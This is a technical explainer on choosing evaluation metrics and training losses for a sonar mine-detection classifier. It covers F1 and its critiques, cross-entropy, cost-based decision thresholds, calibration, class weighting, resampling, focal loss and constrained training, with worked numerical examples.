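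F2 nevertheless puts the three models in the order this commander would want, with 0.84 for Model B, 0.70 for Model A and 0.61 for Model C. An incorrect ratio does no harm when the candidates are far enough apart, but it can lead to the wrong choice when they are closer. Suppose the contractor raises Model B's threshold, so that it finds 96 mines instead of 98 and makes 62 false alarms instead of 82. F2 rises to 0.86, and the team adopts the change. The change avoids 20 dives but misses two more mines, which at the commander's ratio of 50 is as bad as 100 extra dives.

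### How the number of mines changes F1

Like precision and recall, F1 does not count correct rejections. But more rocks usually bring more false alarms, which lower the score. The next table keeps each model's error rates the same and changes only the number of mines among the 10,000 contacts.

| Mines among 10,000 contacts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
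| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

F1 ranks the models in order of precision when there are 10 mines and in order of recall when there are 1,000. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) report in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* that F1 sometimes gives exactly the same ranking as precision or recall alone.

F1 should depend somewhat on the number of mines, because the total cost of errors does too, but it can rank models in the wrong order for the mission. In the lane with 10 mines, Model B has the lowest F1 of the three, but at a cost ratio of 50 it also has the lowest total cost, about 93 compared with 224 for Model C. On a practice range with 1,000 mines, Model B would have had the highest F1. As with precision, a tester needs to know the share of targets in the test data before relying on the score.

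The tester also needs to know which class the developer called positive. Lipton and colleagues note that swapping the two classes can change F1 arbitrarily. If the developer treats "harmless" as the positive class, the three models score between 0.996 and 0.998, which makes F1 almost as uninformative as accuracy.

### Published criticism of F1

In *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), Powers argues that F1 is unsuitable for most uses. One of his examples is software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90 per cent of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has a recall of 1.00, a precision of about 0.90 and an F1 of about 0.95. Powers found that developers of such software commonly raised their scores by replacing statistical analysis with guesses like this one. F1 is high in this example because the positive class is common. If 1 contact in 100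 is a mine, a program that reports every contact as a mine has an F1 of about 0.02.

When the costs of errors are unknown, Powers recommends a measure called informedness, which for a mine survey is recall minus the share of harmless contacts that the model reports. It is 0.97 for Model B, 0.70 for Model A and 0.56 for Model C. But informedness also implies a cost ratio. One more hit raises it by 1/100 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/9,900, so the ratio is 99, the number of harmless contacts per mine. With 10 mines instead of 100, it would be 999. A ratio of 99 may suit the convoy better than 1.86, but no commander chose it either, and it is much too high for the quick survey.

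Hand and Christen make a different criticism. They show that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which the weight on recall is the number of real targets divided by the sum of real and reported targets. That weight is 0.50 for Model A, 0.36 for B and 0.63 for C. They argue that the weights should come from the user's problem, and that judging each model with different weights is like comparing one person's height in centimetres with another's in inches. They conclude that F1 is fair only if engineers adjust the thresholds until all the models report the same number of targets.

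This criticism matters most to someone who wants a fixed average of the two percentages, which a commander weighing missed mines against wasted dives has less reason to want. The exchange rate between missed mines and wasted dives is 1.86 for all three models because they have the same F1. For the mine survey, the stronger objection is that 1.86 is far from the commander's ratio. Having every model report the same number of targets is still a useful test condition when the divers can check only a fixed number of contacts, since the best model is then the one with the most hits.

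### When F1 is a reasonable default

Christen and colleagues found that many publications give no reason for using F1, or say only that it is common in their field or that earlier work used it. There are better reasons to use it. A project often needs a single number, for example to choose a winner among competing systems, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge. F1 is familiar, and a model can't score well on it by ignoring rare targets. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it also penalises extreme imbalance between precision and recall. A model with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.01 has an arithmetic mean of 0.51 but an F1 of 0.02. Users also often cannot say how serious each kind of error is. Hand and Christen say that even doctors find it very difficult to weigh a missed disease against a false diagnosis.

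F1 scores from different projects are not always comparable, since Model B's F1 ranges from 0.19 to 0.95 depending only on the number of mines. Comparisons are sound when all the models run on the same test set, or at least on sets with the same share of targets. F1 protects against guessing only when the positive class is rare.

The argument from unknown costs is harder to judge. For models that score between 0.50 and 0.90, using F1 means assuming that a miss is between 1.2 and 3 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for a program that tags routine reports for an analyst, who loses a few minutes to an irrelevant report and can probably find a missing one by another route. Even Powers accepts that F1 is not unreasonable when only one class matters, and that the error from using it is sometimes small. Using F1 is also harmless when one candidate has both fewer misses and fewer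 false alarms than its rivals, because that candidate has the highest F1 and the lowest total cost, whatever the relative cost of the two errors. This often happens early in a project, when a better sensor or more training data reduces both kinds of error.

Piérard and colleagues observe that choosing a score is delicate for the organiser of a public benchmark, who does not know how its readers will use the models. A defence programme has much less excuse for not knowing, because it has a concept of employment and a commander to ask. Even a range as wide as 20 to 80 shows that F1 is the wrong basis for choosing a mine detector. If the best model changes within the range, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives a way to average the expected loss over the costs that users will meet in deployment.

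Testers should ask for precision and recall separately, whatever metric the contractor prefers. Lipton and colleagues consider the two more informative than F1 alone. From precision, recall and the number of real targets in the test set, a tester can calculate the number of misses and false alarms and apply the commander's ratio to them.

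## Cross-entropy, and when moving the decision threshold is enough

Teams use metrics such as F1 to choose among finished models, whereas the loss function shapes a model during training. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, also called log loss. Its formula does not include the relative seriousness of different types of error. The usual justification is that a model trained on cross-entropy produces probabilities, so anyone can apply a commander's priorities afterwards by moving the decision threshold. This is often right, but it depends on conditions that testers can check.

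### What cross-entropy rewards

For a contact with score s and label y, the penalty is

ℓ(s, y) = −[y × ln s + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

Since y is 1 for a mine and 0 for anything else, only one of the two terms counts for any contact:

- a mine with a score of 0.3 adds −ln 0.3 = 1.20
- a rock with a score of 0.7 adds −ln(1 − 0.7) = 1.20

Cross-entropy weighs the two errors equally, as the squared difference does, but it penalises confident errors more heavily. A mine with a score of 0.01 adds 4.61, nearly four times as much as the mine at 0.3. Under the squared difference, it would add only twice as much.

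Suppose 200 contacts look identical on sonar and 60 of them are mines. The model has to give them all the same score. A score of 0.5 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.69 per contact, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.76. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the score is 0.3, the true share of mines. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule, and the squared difference is another example.

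A commander who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would send divers to all 200 contacts whether the model scored them 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Cross-entropy still pushes the score towards 0.3, because it rewards accurate probabilities even when they don't change the decision.

### The threshold that minimises cost

The earlier comparison of expected costs, which gave the best threshold for a given cost ratio, assumed that only errors have a cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule, in which all four outcomes may have one. Reporting a contact is cheaper when its probability of being a mine exceeds

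t = (false alarm − correct rejection) / [(false alarm − correct rejection) + (miss − hit)]

where each name stands for the cost of that outcome. If hits and correct rejections cost nothing, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs R, this becomes

t = 1 / (1 + R)

At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.0196. A commander whose ratio is between 20 and 80 needs a threshold between 0.048 and 0.012. The default threshold of 0.5 is correct only for a ratio of 1.

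Elkan warned that people often measure the four costs from different baselines. In a set of German loan data, the published costs were 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The same mistake can occur in a mine survey. If a false alarm takes an hour of diving, a hit takes that hour too, unless the divers would have had to deal with the mine anyway. Including that hour in the cost of a hit changes the threshold to 1/R. The change is negligible at a ratio of 50, where the threshold becomes 0.0200, but at a ratio of 2 the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

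### A loss that covers every cost ratio

Each threshold t is the best one for some commander, namely one with a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t. Cross-entropy adds up the costs that all these commanders would bear if they used the same model. Scale the costs so that a miss costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, and let C(t) be the average cost per contact when the operator reports everything that scores above t. Then

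cross-entropy = ∫ C(t) × 1/(t(1 − t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) showed how to read proper scoring rules in this way, and credited the most general form of the theorem to Schervish (1989). For the mine with a score of 0.3, the formula gives the same penalty as before. Operators miss the mine at every threshold t from 0.3 to 1. The cost of a miss is 1 − t, multiplying this by the weight gives 1/t, and the area under 1/t from 0.3 to 1 is 1.20.

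The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) is smallest at 0.5 and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Every doubling of the cost ratio receives the same weight, so ratios from 1 to 2 count as much as ratios from 25 to 50. Ratios below 1, where a wasted dive is worse than a missed mine, count as much as ratios above 1. Sharma (2026) points out in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* that the weights add up to infinity, so the result is strictly a weighted total over all thresholds, though people often call it an average.

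Training therefore optimises the model partly for decisions that no commander in the programme will make. Raising a mine's score from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers the loss by ln 3, or about 1.10, and so does raising another mine's score from 0.3 to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.0196, the first change adds a mine to the divers' list that they would otherwise have missed. The second has no effect on the list because that mine was already on it.

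Cross-entropy is still a better default for rare, dangerous targets than the squared difference, which weights all decision thresholds equally, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out. Cross-entropy gives the range where a miss is 20 to 80 times as bad as a false alarm the same weight as the range where it is 1 to 4 times as bad. The squared difference gives the first range less than an eighth of the weight it gives the second.

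### The case for leaving the loss alone

Suppose a model's scores equal the true chance that each contact is a mine, given everything the sonar recorded. Reporting every contact that scores above 1/(1 + R) then gives the lowest expected cost that any model, trained with any loss function, could achieve with the same recordings, for every value of R. The convoy's commander can set the threshold at 0.0196 and the commander of a quick survey can set it at 0.5 on the same model, so testers have one model to examine instead of two.

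Elkan recommended this approach for the two families of algorithm he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He advised engineers to train on the data as they find it and then calculate each decision from the probabilities and the costs. The machine learning library scikit-learn has a tool that searches for the lowest-cost threshold after training, and its documentation includes an example on card fraud in which the cost depends on the size of each transaction. A navy could likewise vary the threshold by location, using 0.005 in the main channel, where a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, and 0.048 in an anchorage where a miss is as bad as 20.

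Probabilities can also be adapted to a lane with fewer mines. Elkan proved a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of a mine in the new lane / odds of a mine in the training data)

If 1 contact in 100 was a mine in the training data but only 1 in 1,000 is a mine in the new lane, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.011 and drops below the convoy's threshold. The formula assumes that neither mines nor rocks look different in the new lane than they did in training, so it does not correct for a muddier seabed or a different sonar.

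Research on training methods gives some support for moving the threshold. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) compares choosing a threshold for estimated probabilities with training on a loss that balances the two classes. Under mild conditions, both methods approach the best possible result as the data grow, at least when the goal is to do equally well on both classes. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* cites a 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues, who concluded that ordinary training followed by recalibration gave the greatest net benefit. Moving a threshold also takes far less computation than retraining, so it makes sense for a programme to try it first.

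The weak point is the assumption that each contact's score equals its true probability of being a mine, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A model that scores all 10,000 contacts in the survey at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, because 100 of them are mines, but it reports none of them at a threshold of 0.0196. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about weather forecasters who always quote the long-run average. The choice of training loss is irrelevant only if the model is calibrated near the threshold and separates mines from rocks there as well as any alternative would.

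### Poor calibration at very low probabilities

For the convoy, the scores around 0.02 are the ones that matter. If an overconfident model gives a score of 0.005 to contacts that are mines 3 per cent of the time, the operator never sees them, although the commander would want divers to check them all. Flores and colleagues note that calibration errors elsewhere do no harm to a decision at a single threshold, as long as the true probability of a target is above the threshold for contacts that score above it and below the threshold for contacts that score below it. A contractor's claim that a model is "well calibrated" is therefore useful only if it covers the scores in use.

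Summary figures can hide errors in low scores. A common check sorts scores into ten equal-width bins and compares the average score in each bin with the observed share of targets. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.1 and contains the thresholds for all cost ratios above 9. Within that bin, scores that are too low for some contacts can offset scores that are too high for others. A tester should ask for much finer bins at the low end.

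Fine bins need a lot of data. If 500 contacts score close to 0.02 and 10 of them turn out to be mines, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 3.6 per cent. These rates correspond to cost ratios from about 100 down to 27, so even 500 contacts are too few to confirm that the threshold matches a ratio of 50.

A small average error in the scores is not much reassurance either. Sharma proves that the extra cost at a fixed threshold is no larger than the typical gap between the scores and the true probabilities. On the scale where a miss and a false alarm together cost 1, a gap of 0.01 limits the extra cost to 0.01 per contact. But missing all 100 mines among 10,000 contacts would cost only 0.0098 per contact, so the bound does not rule this out.

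Calibration also differs between types of model trained on the same records. *A Consequentialist Critique* compared logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, at predicting breast cancer. XGBoost was slightly worse at ranking patients by risk but much better calibrated, and its cross-entropy was lower overall. A result for one type of model therefore can't replace a measurement of the delivered model.

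In a test, poor calibration appears as a gap between the calculated threshold and the one with the lowest total cost. To find it, the tester computes the total cost on labelled contacts at the calculated threshold, 0.0196, and at a range of others. If the cost is much lower at 0.004, the scores near the threshold are probably too low. Elkan recommended choosing the threshold by experiment in such cases, because scores can be too extreme and still rank contacts correctly. The tester can instead recalibrate the scores. One well-known method, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the log-odds of every score by the same factor. This may correct the average error but leave scores close to 0.02 inaccurate.

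### Models too simple for every cost ratio

Lowering the threshold adds contacts in the order the model ranked them. If the model ranks low-probability contacts badly, no threshold will fix the ranking. This can happen when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "approximation error" for the distance between the truth and the closest function a model can represent.

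Buja and colleagues illustrated the effect with artificial data that Hand and Vinciotti had designed in 2003. Two measurements placed each of 4,000 points in a square, and a point's true probability of belonging to the target class rose with its angle around one corner. The best boundary was therefore a straight line whose angle depended on the threshold. Logistic regression trained on cross-entropy produced a line at a compromise angle that suited a threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold to 0.3 shifted the line but didn't turn it, because the boundaries of a fitted logistic regression model are parallel at all thresholds. When they trained the same model on a loss that concentrated its weight around 0.3, the line came close to the correct one.

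They then randomly split the medical records of 724 people, some with diabetes, into training and test sets 400 times. They used cross-entropy for half of the splits and a loss weighted towards high thresholds for the other half. When a false alarm was 19 times as bad as a miss, the weighted loss clearly reduced the overall harm from errors. The improvement was borderline when a false alarm was 9 times as bad, and the harm was slightly greater when the two were equally bad. The mine commander's priority is the opposite of the first case, but the same reasoning applies at low thresholds.

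Sharma's experiments on synthetic data suggest that the gain can be small. Each of 20 runs trained a simple two-variable model on 1,500 examples and measured the extra cost for three groups of users with different thresholds. When the model could represent the true relationship, cross-entropy had the lowest average cost for the worst-served group, though the differences were within the margin of error. When it could not, three other losses, including the plain squared difference, reduced that cost by about 4 per cent. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Sharma used AI tools to develop the mathematics and run the experiments. The three groups also had typical cost ratios of 4, 1 and 0.25, all far below 50.

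Buja and colleagues expected flexible models to benefit less than linear ones, so a large neural network with plenty of data may gain little from a different loss. This is less certain for a compact network that has to run on a drone's processor, or for one trained on a few hundred mines. If the loss is the problem, a tester would see recall at the mission threshold stay poor even after recalibration. The most direct check is to have the contractor train a second model of the same size on a loss that gives more weight to misses, and have the tester compare the two at that threshold.

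### When the best model depends on the cost ratio

Engineers who compare models by cross-entropy can choose the wrong one even if every model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two new models for the mine survey each split the 10,000 contacts into a suspicious group and the rest, and give all contacts within a group the same score.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts in the suspicious group | 60 | 1,000 |
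| Mines in the suspicious group | 54 | 95 |
| Score of the suspicious group | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| Score of the rest | 0.0046 | 0.0006 |
| Cross-entropy per contact | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1 | 52 | 100 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 50 | 2,306 | 1,155 |

Model D has the lower cross-entropy and is better for the quick survey. For the convoy, its total cost is twice Model E's, provided the divers have time to check 1,000 contacts. Moving Model D's threshold does not help, because the only way to find its 46 missed mines is to report all 10,000 contacts, for a total cost of 9,900. The two models have the same total cost when the cost ratio is about 22.

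*A Consequentialist Critique* reports a similar reversal on real data. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer her a preventive drug, and the proposed thresholds range from 1.66 to 3 per cent. These correspond to cost ratios from 59 to 32, close to the mine commander's. The paper compares four models: two logistic regressions, an ordinary XGBoost model, and an XGBoost model modified during training to focus on a threshold of 2 per cent. The modified model had the worst cross-entropy over all thresholds (0.193, compared with 0.155 for ordinary XGBoost) but the best between 1.66 and 3 per cent (0.0123, compared with 0.0153 for each of the others).

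This is the most relevant published result here for a commander with a ratio near 50, but it comes from one dataset and is reported without margins of error. Some of the gain may also come from better calibration in the narrow range, which recalibrating the ordinary model might have achieved too.

Testers can use the same restricted measure. For cost ratios between 20 and 80, they raise every score below 0.012 to 0.012, lower every score above 0.048 to 0.048, compute the cross-entropy, and subtract the cross-entropy of a perfect model under the same limits. Changes in score outside that range then have no effect. The total over all contacts is 62 for Model D and 40 for Model E. This reverses the order, so Model E, the better model for the convoy, ranks first.

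### Checkpoints chosen by another metric

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later deliver one of them. They may train on cross-entropy and then choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy or F1. The argument for leaving the loss unchanged does not apply to this choice. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, a score based on a single threshold reflects only whether each probability is above or below it. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is the same whether a mine scores 0.01 or 0.4, so it gives no reason to prefer a checkpoint whose scores are useful around 0.02. Engineers who relied on it would also select Model D over Model E.

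Researchers rarely report measures that would reveal the difference. *A Consequentialist Critique* used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of the three, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers. Fewer than 15 per cent used a proper scoring rule. These figures cover academic papers, and defence contractors may select checkpoints differently.

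The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to have developers state which metrics they used in training and, if different, in evaluation. A tester with access to the training records can check whether the delivered checkpoint is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. If an earlier checkpoint's errors do less total harm at the mission threshold, the contractor can deliver that checkpoint without retraining.

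### Fixed thresholds and missing scores

A commander can move the threshold only if the system allows it. In some products the manufacturer has fixed the threshold, and others give the operator a list of detections without scores. According to the guidebook, the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system that contains it.

In that situation a test run produces one count of misses and one of false alarms. If these are Model A's 30 misses and 30 false alarms, the total cost at a cost ratio of 50 is 1,530. The tester cannot tell whether a lower threshold would reduce that total to 200 or only add false alarms, so the programme manager does not know whether to ask for a new threshold or a new model. If the manufacturer states the threshold and the scores are calibrated, the tester can at least calculate the implied cost ratio, which is 3 for a threshold of 0.25.

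Lowering the sensitivity control on the operator's console may also stop adding detections below a certain point, because software can discard low-scoring contacts before they reach the console, for example to save storage or bandwidth. If the software drops everything below 0.1, setting the control to 0.02 gives the same detections as setting it to 0.1. A tester can find this cutoff by replaying the same recording at progressively lower settings and noting where the number of detections stops rising.

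## Class weights, resampling and losses built from mission costs

Moving the decision threshold applies a commander's priorities after training. Engineers can also build the priorities into training by changing how much each error adds to the loss, which examples the algorithm learns from, or what the loss measures. This can improve a model that performs poorly at every threshold. It also changes what the model's scores mean, and a tester who doesn't know about the change may set a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

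### Weighted cross-entropy

The simplest method multiplies the penalty for every mine by a weight w:

ℓ(s, y) = −[w × y × ln s + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

With a weight of w = 50 on mines, a mine with a score of 0.3 adds 60.2 to the loss instead of 1.20, while a rock with a score of 0.7 still adds 1.20. Training therefore raises the scores of contacts that could be either a mine or a rock.

Suppose 1,000 contacts look identical on sonar and 20 of them are mines. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when they all score 0.02. With a weight of 50, the 20 mines count as 1,000, against 980 rocks, so the loss is lowest at a score of 1,000 ÷ 1,980, or 0.505. In general, a contact with a true probability p of being a mine gets the score

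s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

which is the same as multiplying its odds by w. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, derive an equivalent formula. The score is above 0.5 exactly when p is above 1/(1 + w), which is 1/51 for a weight of 50. In the ideal case, a weighted model with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the divers the same list as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1/51.

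Using the commander's ratio to set both the training weight and the decision threshold counts the priority twice. Suppose an engineer trains with a weight of 50 on mines, and months later an installer who knows the ratio lowers the threshold to 1/51. The system then reports every contact with more than a 1 in 2,501 chance of being a mine, as if one missed mine were as bad as 2,500 wasted dives instead of 50. Either step would be correct on its own, but together they may make the divers check most of the lane.

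The weighted scores are also no longer probabilities. Only 2 per cent of the contacts that score about 0.5 are mines. The tester can recover the true probabilities by dividing the odds by 50, but only if they know the weight.

Engineers often choose the weight without asking about costs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) describes the common strategy of weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. With 100 mines among 10,000 contacts, this gives each mine 99 times the weight of a rock. At a threshold of 0.5, the implied cost ratio is 99, and it would be 999 if the training data had only 10 mines. The ratio depends on the proportion of mines in the data, as it does for informedness, and may be far from the one the commander wants.

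Weights can differ between types of mine, which a single threshold on the chance of a mine cannot reflect. Suppose a missed modern seabed mine has a weight of 50 and a missed drifting mine a weight of 9. A contact with a 3 per cent chance of being a seabed mine then scores 0.61, and one with a 5 per cent chance of being a drifting mine scores 0.32. The divers check the seabed contact first, although it is less likely to be a mine. If a model gives a separate probability for each type, the weights can be applied after training instead and lead to the same choice.

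A well-chosen class weight usually lowers accuracy. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that a loss with unequal class costs does not, in general, produce the classifier with the fewest errors, even with unlimited data. In one of Finocchiaro and colleagues' experiments, on loan applications, weighting cut the average cost from 0.80 to 0.63 while accuracy fell from 69 to 50 per cent. A contract that also set a minimum accuracy could rule out the model with the lower average cost.

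### Resampling and correcting the odds

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Engineers can copy mines, discard rocks, or create artificial mines. Training on 50 copies of every mine gives the same total loss as giving each mine a weight of 50. SMOTE, a popular technique from 2002, creates each artificial example by interpolating between a real one and one of its near neighbours.

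Suppose an engineer trains a model on half mines and half clutter, and the navy uses it in a lane where 1 per cent of contacts are mines. The odds of a mine were 1 to 1 in training but are 1 to 99 in the lane, so by Elkan's formula the tester must divide the odds behind every score by 99. A score of 0.99 represents odds of 99 to 1, which the correction reduces to 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance that the contact is a mine. A score of 0.50 becomes a 1 per cent chance. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) credits a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues with observing that discarding examples distorts probabilities and requires a correction.

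Weights and resampling multiply each other. The table shows their effect in a lane where 1 per cent of contacts are mines.

| Training | Factor on the odds | Score of a contact with a 2% chance of being a mine | Correct threshold for a cost ratio of 50 | Implied cost ratio at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Weight of 50 on mines | 50 | 0.505 | 0.50 | 50 |
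| Half mines, half clutter | 99 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 99 |
| Both | 4,950 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4,950 |

The correction works if the engineer discarded rocks at random. But engineers often keep the rocks that look most like mines, because the model learns more from them. The rocks in the training data then differ from those in the lane, so no single factor can restore the probabilities. SMOTE causes a similar problem by changing what the mines look like. In both cases, the contractor can recalibrate the scores on a representative sample of contacts.

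Resampling has other drawbacks. Discarding rocks to match the 100 mines removes 9,800 of the 9,900 rocks, and with them much of what the model could have learned about harmless objects. Copying mines keeps the rocks, but the model sees the same 100 mines repeatedly and may memorise them.

### When representative data are the wrong data

Testers normally want training data that resemble what the system will encounter in the field. The Department of Defense guidebook makes an exception for missions in which a system must work well on very rare events. Before officials accredit data for these missions, they must establish that the system succeeds under the most important conditions. Representative data are insufficient for this purpose and "may be counterproductive".

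Suppose 2 of the 100 mines in a representative survey are of a dangerous new type. A model can miss both with little effect on its overall training loss. Copying the two recordings gives them more weight but adds no information about how the type looks from another angle or half buried in mud. Engineers need new recordings for that, from practice targets or simulation. According to the guidebook, synthetic data is likely to be especially common in such cases.

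Test sets also need more examples of the new mines. If a test set contains two, a model that finds only half of the new mines would still find both in one test out of four. A test set with 60 would measure recall much more precisely, but testers could not use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a real lane. They need a representative sample of clutter for that, and they can then combine the two results to calculate the total cost.

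### Why weights fade in deep networks

The formula for weighted scores assumes that the model must give similar contacts the same score, even when some are mines and others are rocks. A large neural network may have enough parameters to fit each training contact individually. Once it scores every training mine near 1 and every training rock near 0, almost no error is left for the weight to magnify.

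Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested class weights on networks trained to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. The weights ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

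The networks also agreed about individual pictures. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted networks gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82 per cent is somewhat inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting. The comparison still suggests that a 65,000-fold change in relative weight affected the labels no more than a change in random starting values did.

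They found the same fading with other kinds of images and with pairs of sentences, and it persisted when they deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the training images. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

The effect of the weights takes time to fade, however. Engineers usually adapt BERT, the language model in the sentence experiment, with three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the most heavily weighted versions settled. Many contractors stop training much earlier than Byrd and Lipton did, so their weights may still have some effect. The size of that effect depends on when they stopped, which they probably chose for other reasons.

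Two common training settings also preserve part of the effect of weighting: an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no difference. Byrd and Lipton objected that engineers have no principled way to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting. Discarding examples of one class did change the predictions, so they suggested it as a possible alternative to weights when there are enough data.

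Xu and colleagues explained the results mathematically for simple linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes in the training data, weights change how fast training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, weights do change where it lies. The effect of weights should therefore last longest in small models that cannot fit all their training data, which are also the models most likely to need changes beyond a new threshold.

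The effect of the class weight disappears because of the shape of cross-entropy. When the model correctly and confidently classifies a mine, the loss is approximately e⁻ᶻ, where z is the log-odds it assigns to the mine class. Multiplying this loss by a weight of 50 is equivalent to reducing z by ln 50, or about 3.9. That reduction is large when z is 4 but small when z is 40, and z keeps growing as training continues.

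In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replaced this loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. With 1/z, a weight of 50 has the same effect as dividing z by 50, so the weight keeps its influence however large z becomes. In experiments with photographs, classifiers trained with their weighted loss had up to 9 per cent better test accuracy than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. The experiments concerned differences between training and test data, not the costs of errors.

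Their theory also shows that the best weight may no longer equal the ratio the engineer wants to correct. In the case they analysed, one class was τ times as common as the other in training, but the two were equally common in testing, and the recommended weight was about τ³. For a tenfold imbalance, the weight would be about 1,000. A tester therefore can't infer the commander's cost ratio from the weight in such a loss.

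A tester can check whether a weight has worked by taking a representative sample of labelled contacts and looking at those that score close to 0.5. If a weight of 50 on the cross-entropy for mines has taken full effect, about 2 per cent of these contacts will be mines. If about half are mines, the weight no longer has an effect, and a threshold of 0.5 treats a missed mine and a wasted dive as equally bad. A percentage in between suggests a partial effect, although poor calibration from other causes can produce the same result. The observed percentage matters more for setting the threshold than the weight given in the contractor's documents.

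### Focal loss

When nearly all contacts are harmless, the many easy ones can dominate the loss even though each adds very little. If 9,900 rocks each score 0.01, they add 99.5 to the total cross-entropy, as much as 83 mines that score 0.3. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the penalty for contacts that the model already classifies well. Let q be the score that the model gives to the correct answer, so that q is s for a mine and 1 − s for a rock. The penalty is

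−(1 − q)^γ × ln q

where γ is a setting, often 2. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the 9,900 easy rocks together add only 0.01, while a single mine that scores 0.3 adds 0.59. Training then concentrates on the difficult contacts.

Focal loss emphasises difficult contacts, which are not necessarily the ones that matter to the commander. A mine that scores 0.3 and a rock that scores 0.7 each add 0.59 to the loss, so the two errors count equally unless the engineer adds a class weight. A contractor who uses focal loss "because mines are rare" has not yet accounted for the harm of missing one. Focal loss can also direct training towards mislabelled contacts, since a rock labelled "mine" is always difficult.

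Focal loss also distorts probabilities, pulling them towards 0.5. With γ = 2, the loss is lowest when a contact with a 2 per cent chance of being a mine scores about 0.19. A cost ratio of 50 means reporting contacts whose chance of being a mine is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so the best threshold for the score is about 0.19. If the operator sets the score threshold at 1/51 instead, the system reports contacts with as little as a 1 in 49,000 chance of being a mine. The order of the contacts doesn't change, so the contractor can correct the scores by recalibration.

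### Training under a limit on errors

Some commanders prefer a hard limit to a cost ratio. Neyman-Pearson classification, which takes its name from two statisticians of the 1930s, looks for the model with the lowest false-alarm rate among those whose miss rate stays within a limit. The roles can also be reversed, with a limit on false alarms and as few misses as possible. One way to train such a model is to minimise

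false-alarm rate + λ × (miss rate − limit)

and to adjust λ as training proceeds, raising it while the model misses too many mines and lowering it when there is room to spare. Because training needs a smooth loss, engineers replace both rates with approximations.

A cost ratio still applies under the limit, but the algorithm now chooses it. In a survey with 99 rocks for every mine, a final λ of 2 means that training weights a missed mine 198 times as heavily as a false alarm. A tester should ask for λ and show the commander the corresponding ratio. A commander who would not accept 198 wasted dives to find one mine may want to relax the limit.

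When a model gives accurate probabilities, the best way to meet the limit is again to set a threshold, which can be done after training. The number of labelled mines restricts how strict the limit can be. Suppose the commander wants to miss no more than 5 per cent of mines, and the tester has 100 mines that were not used in training. If a threshold misses 5 of them, there is about an even chance that its true miss rate is above 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit, the tester has to choose a threshold that misses no more than one. With fewer than 59 mines, even a threshold that misses none does not give that confidence.

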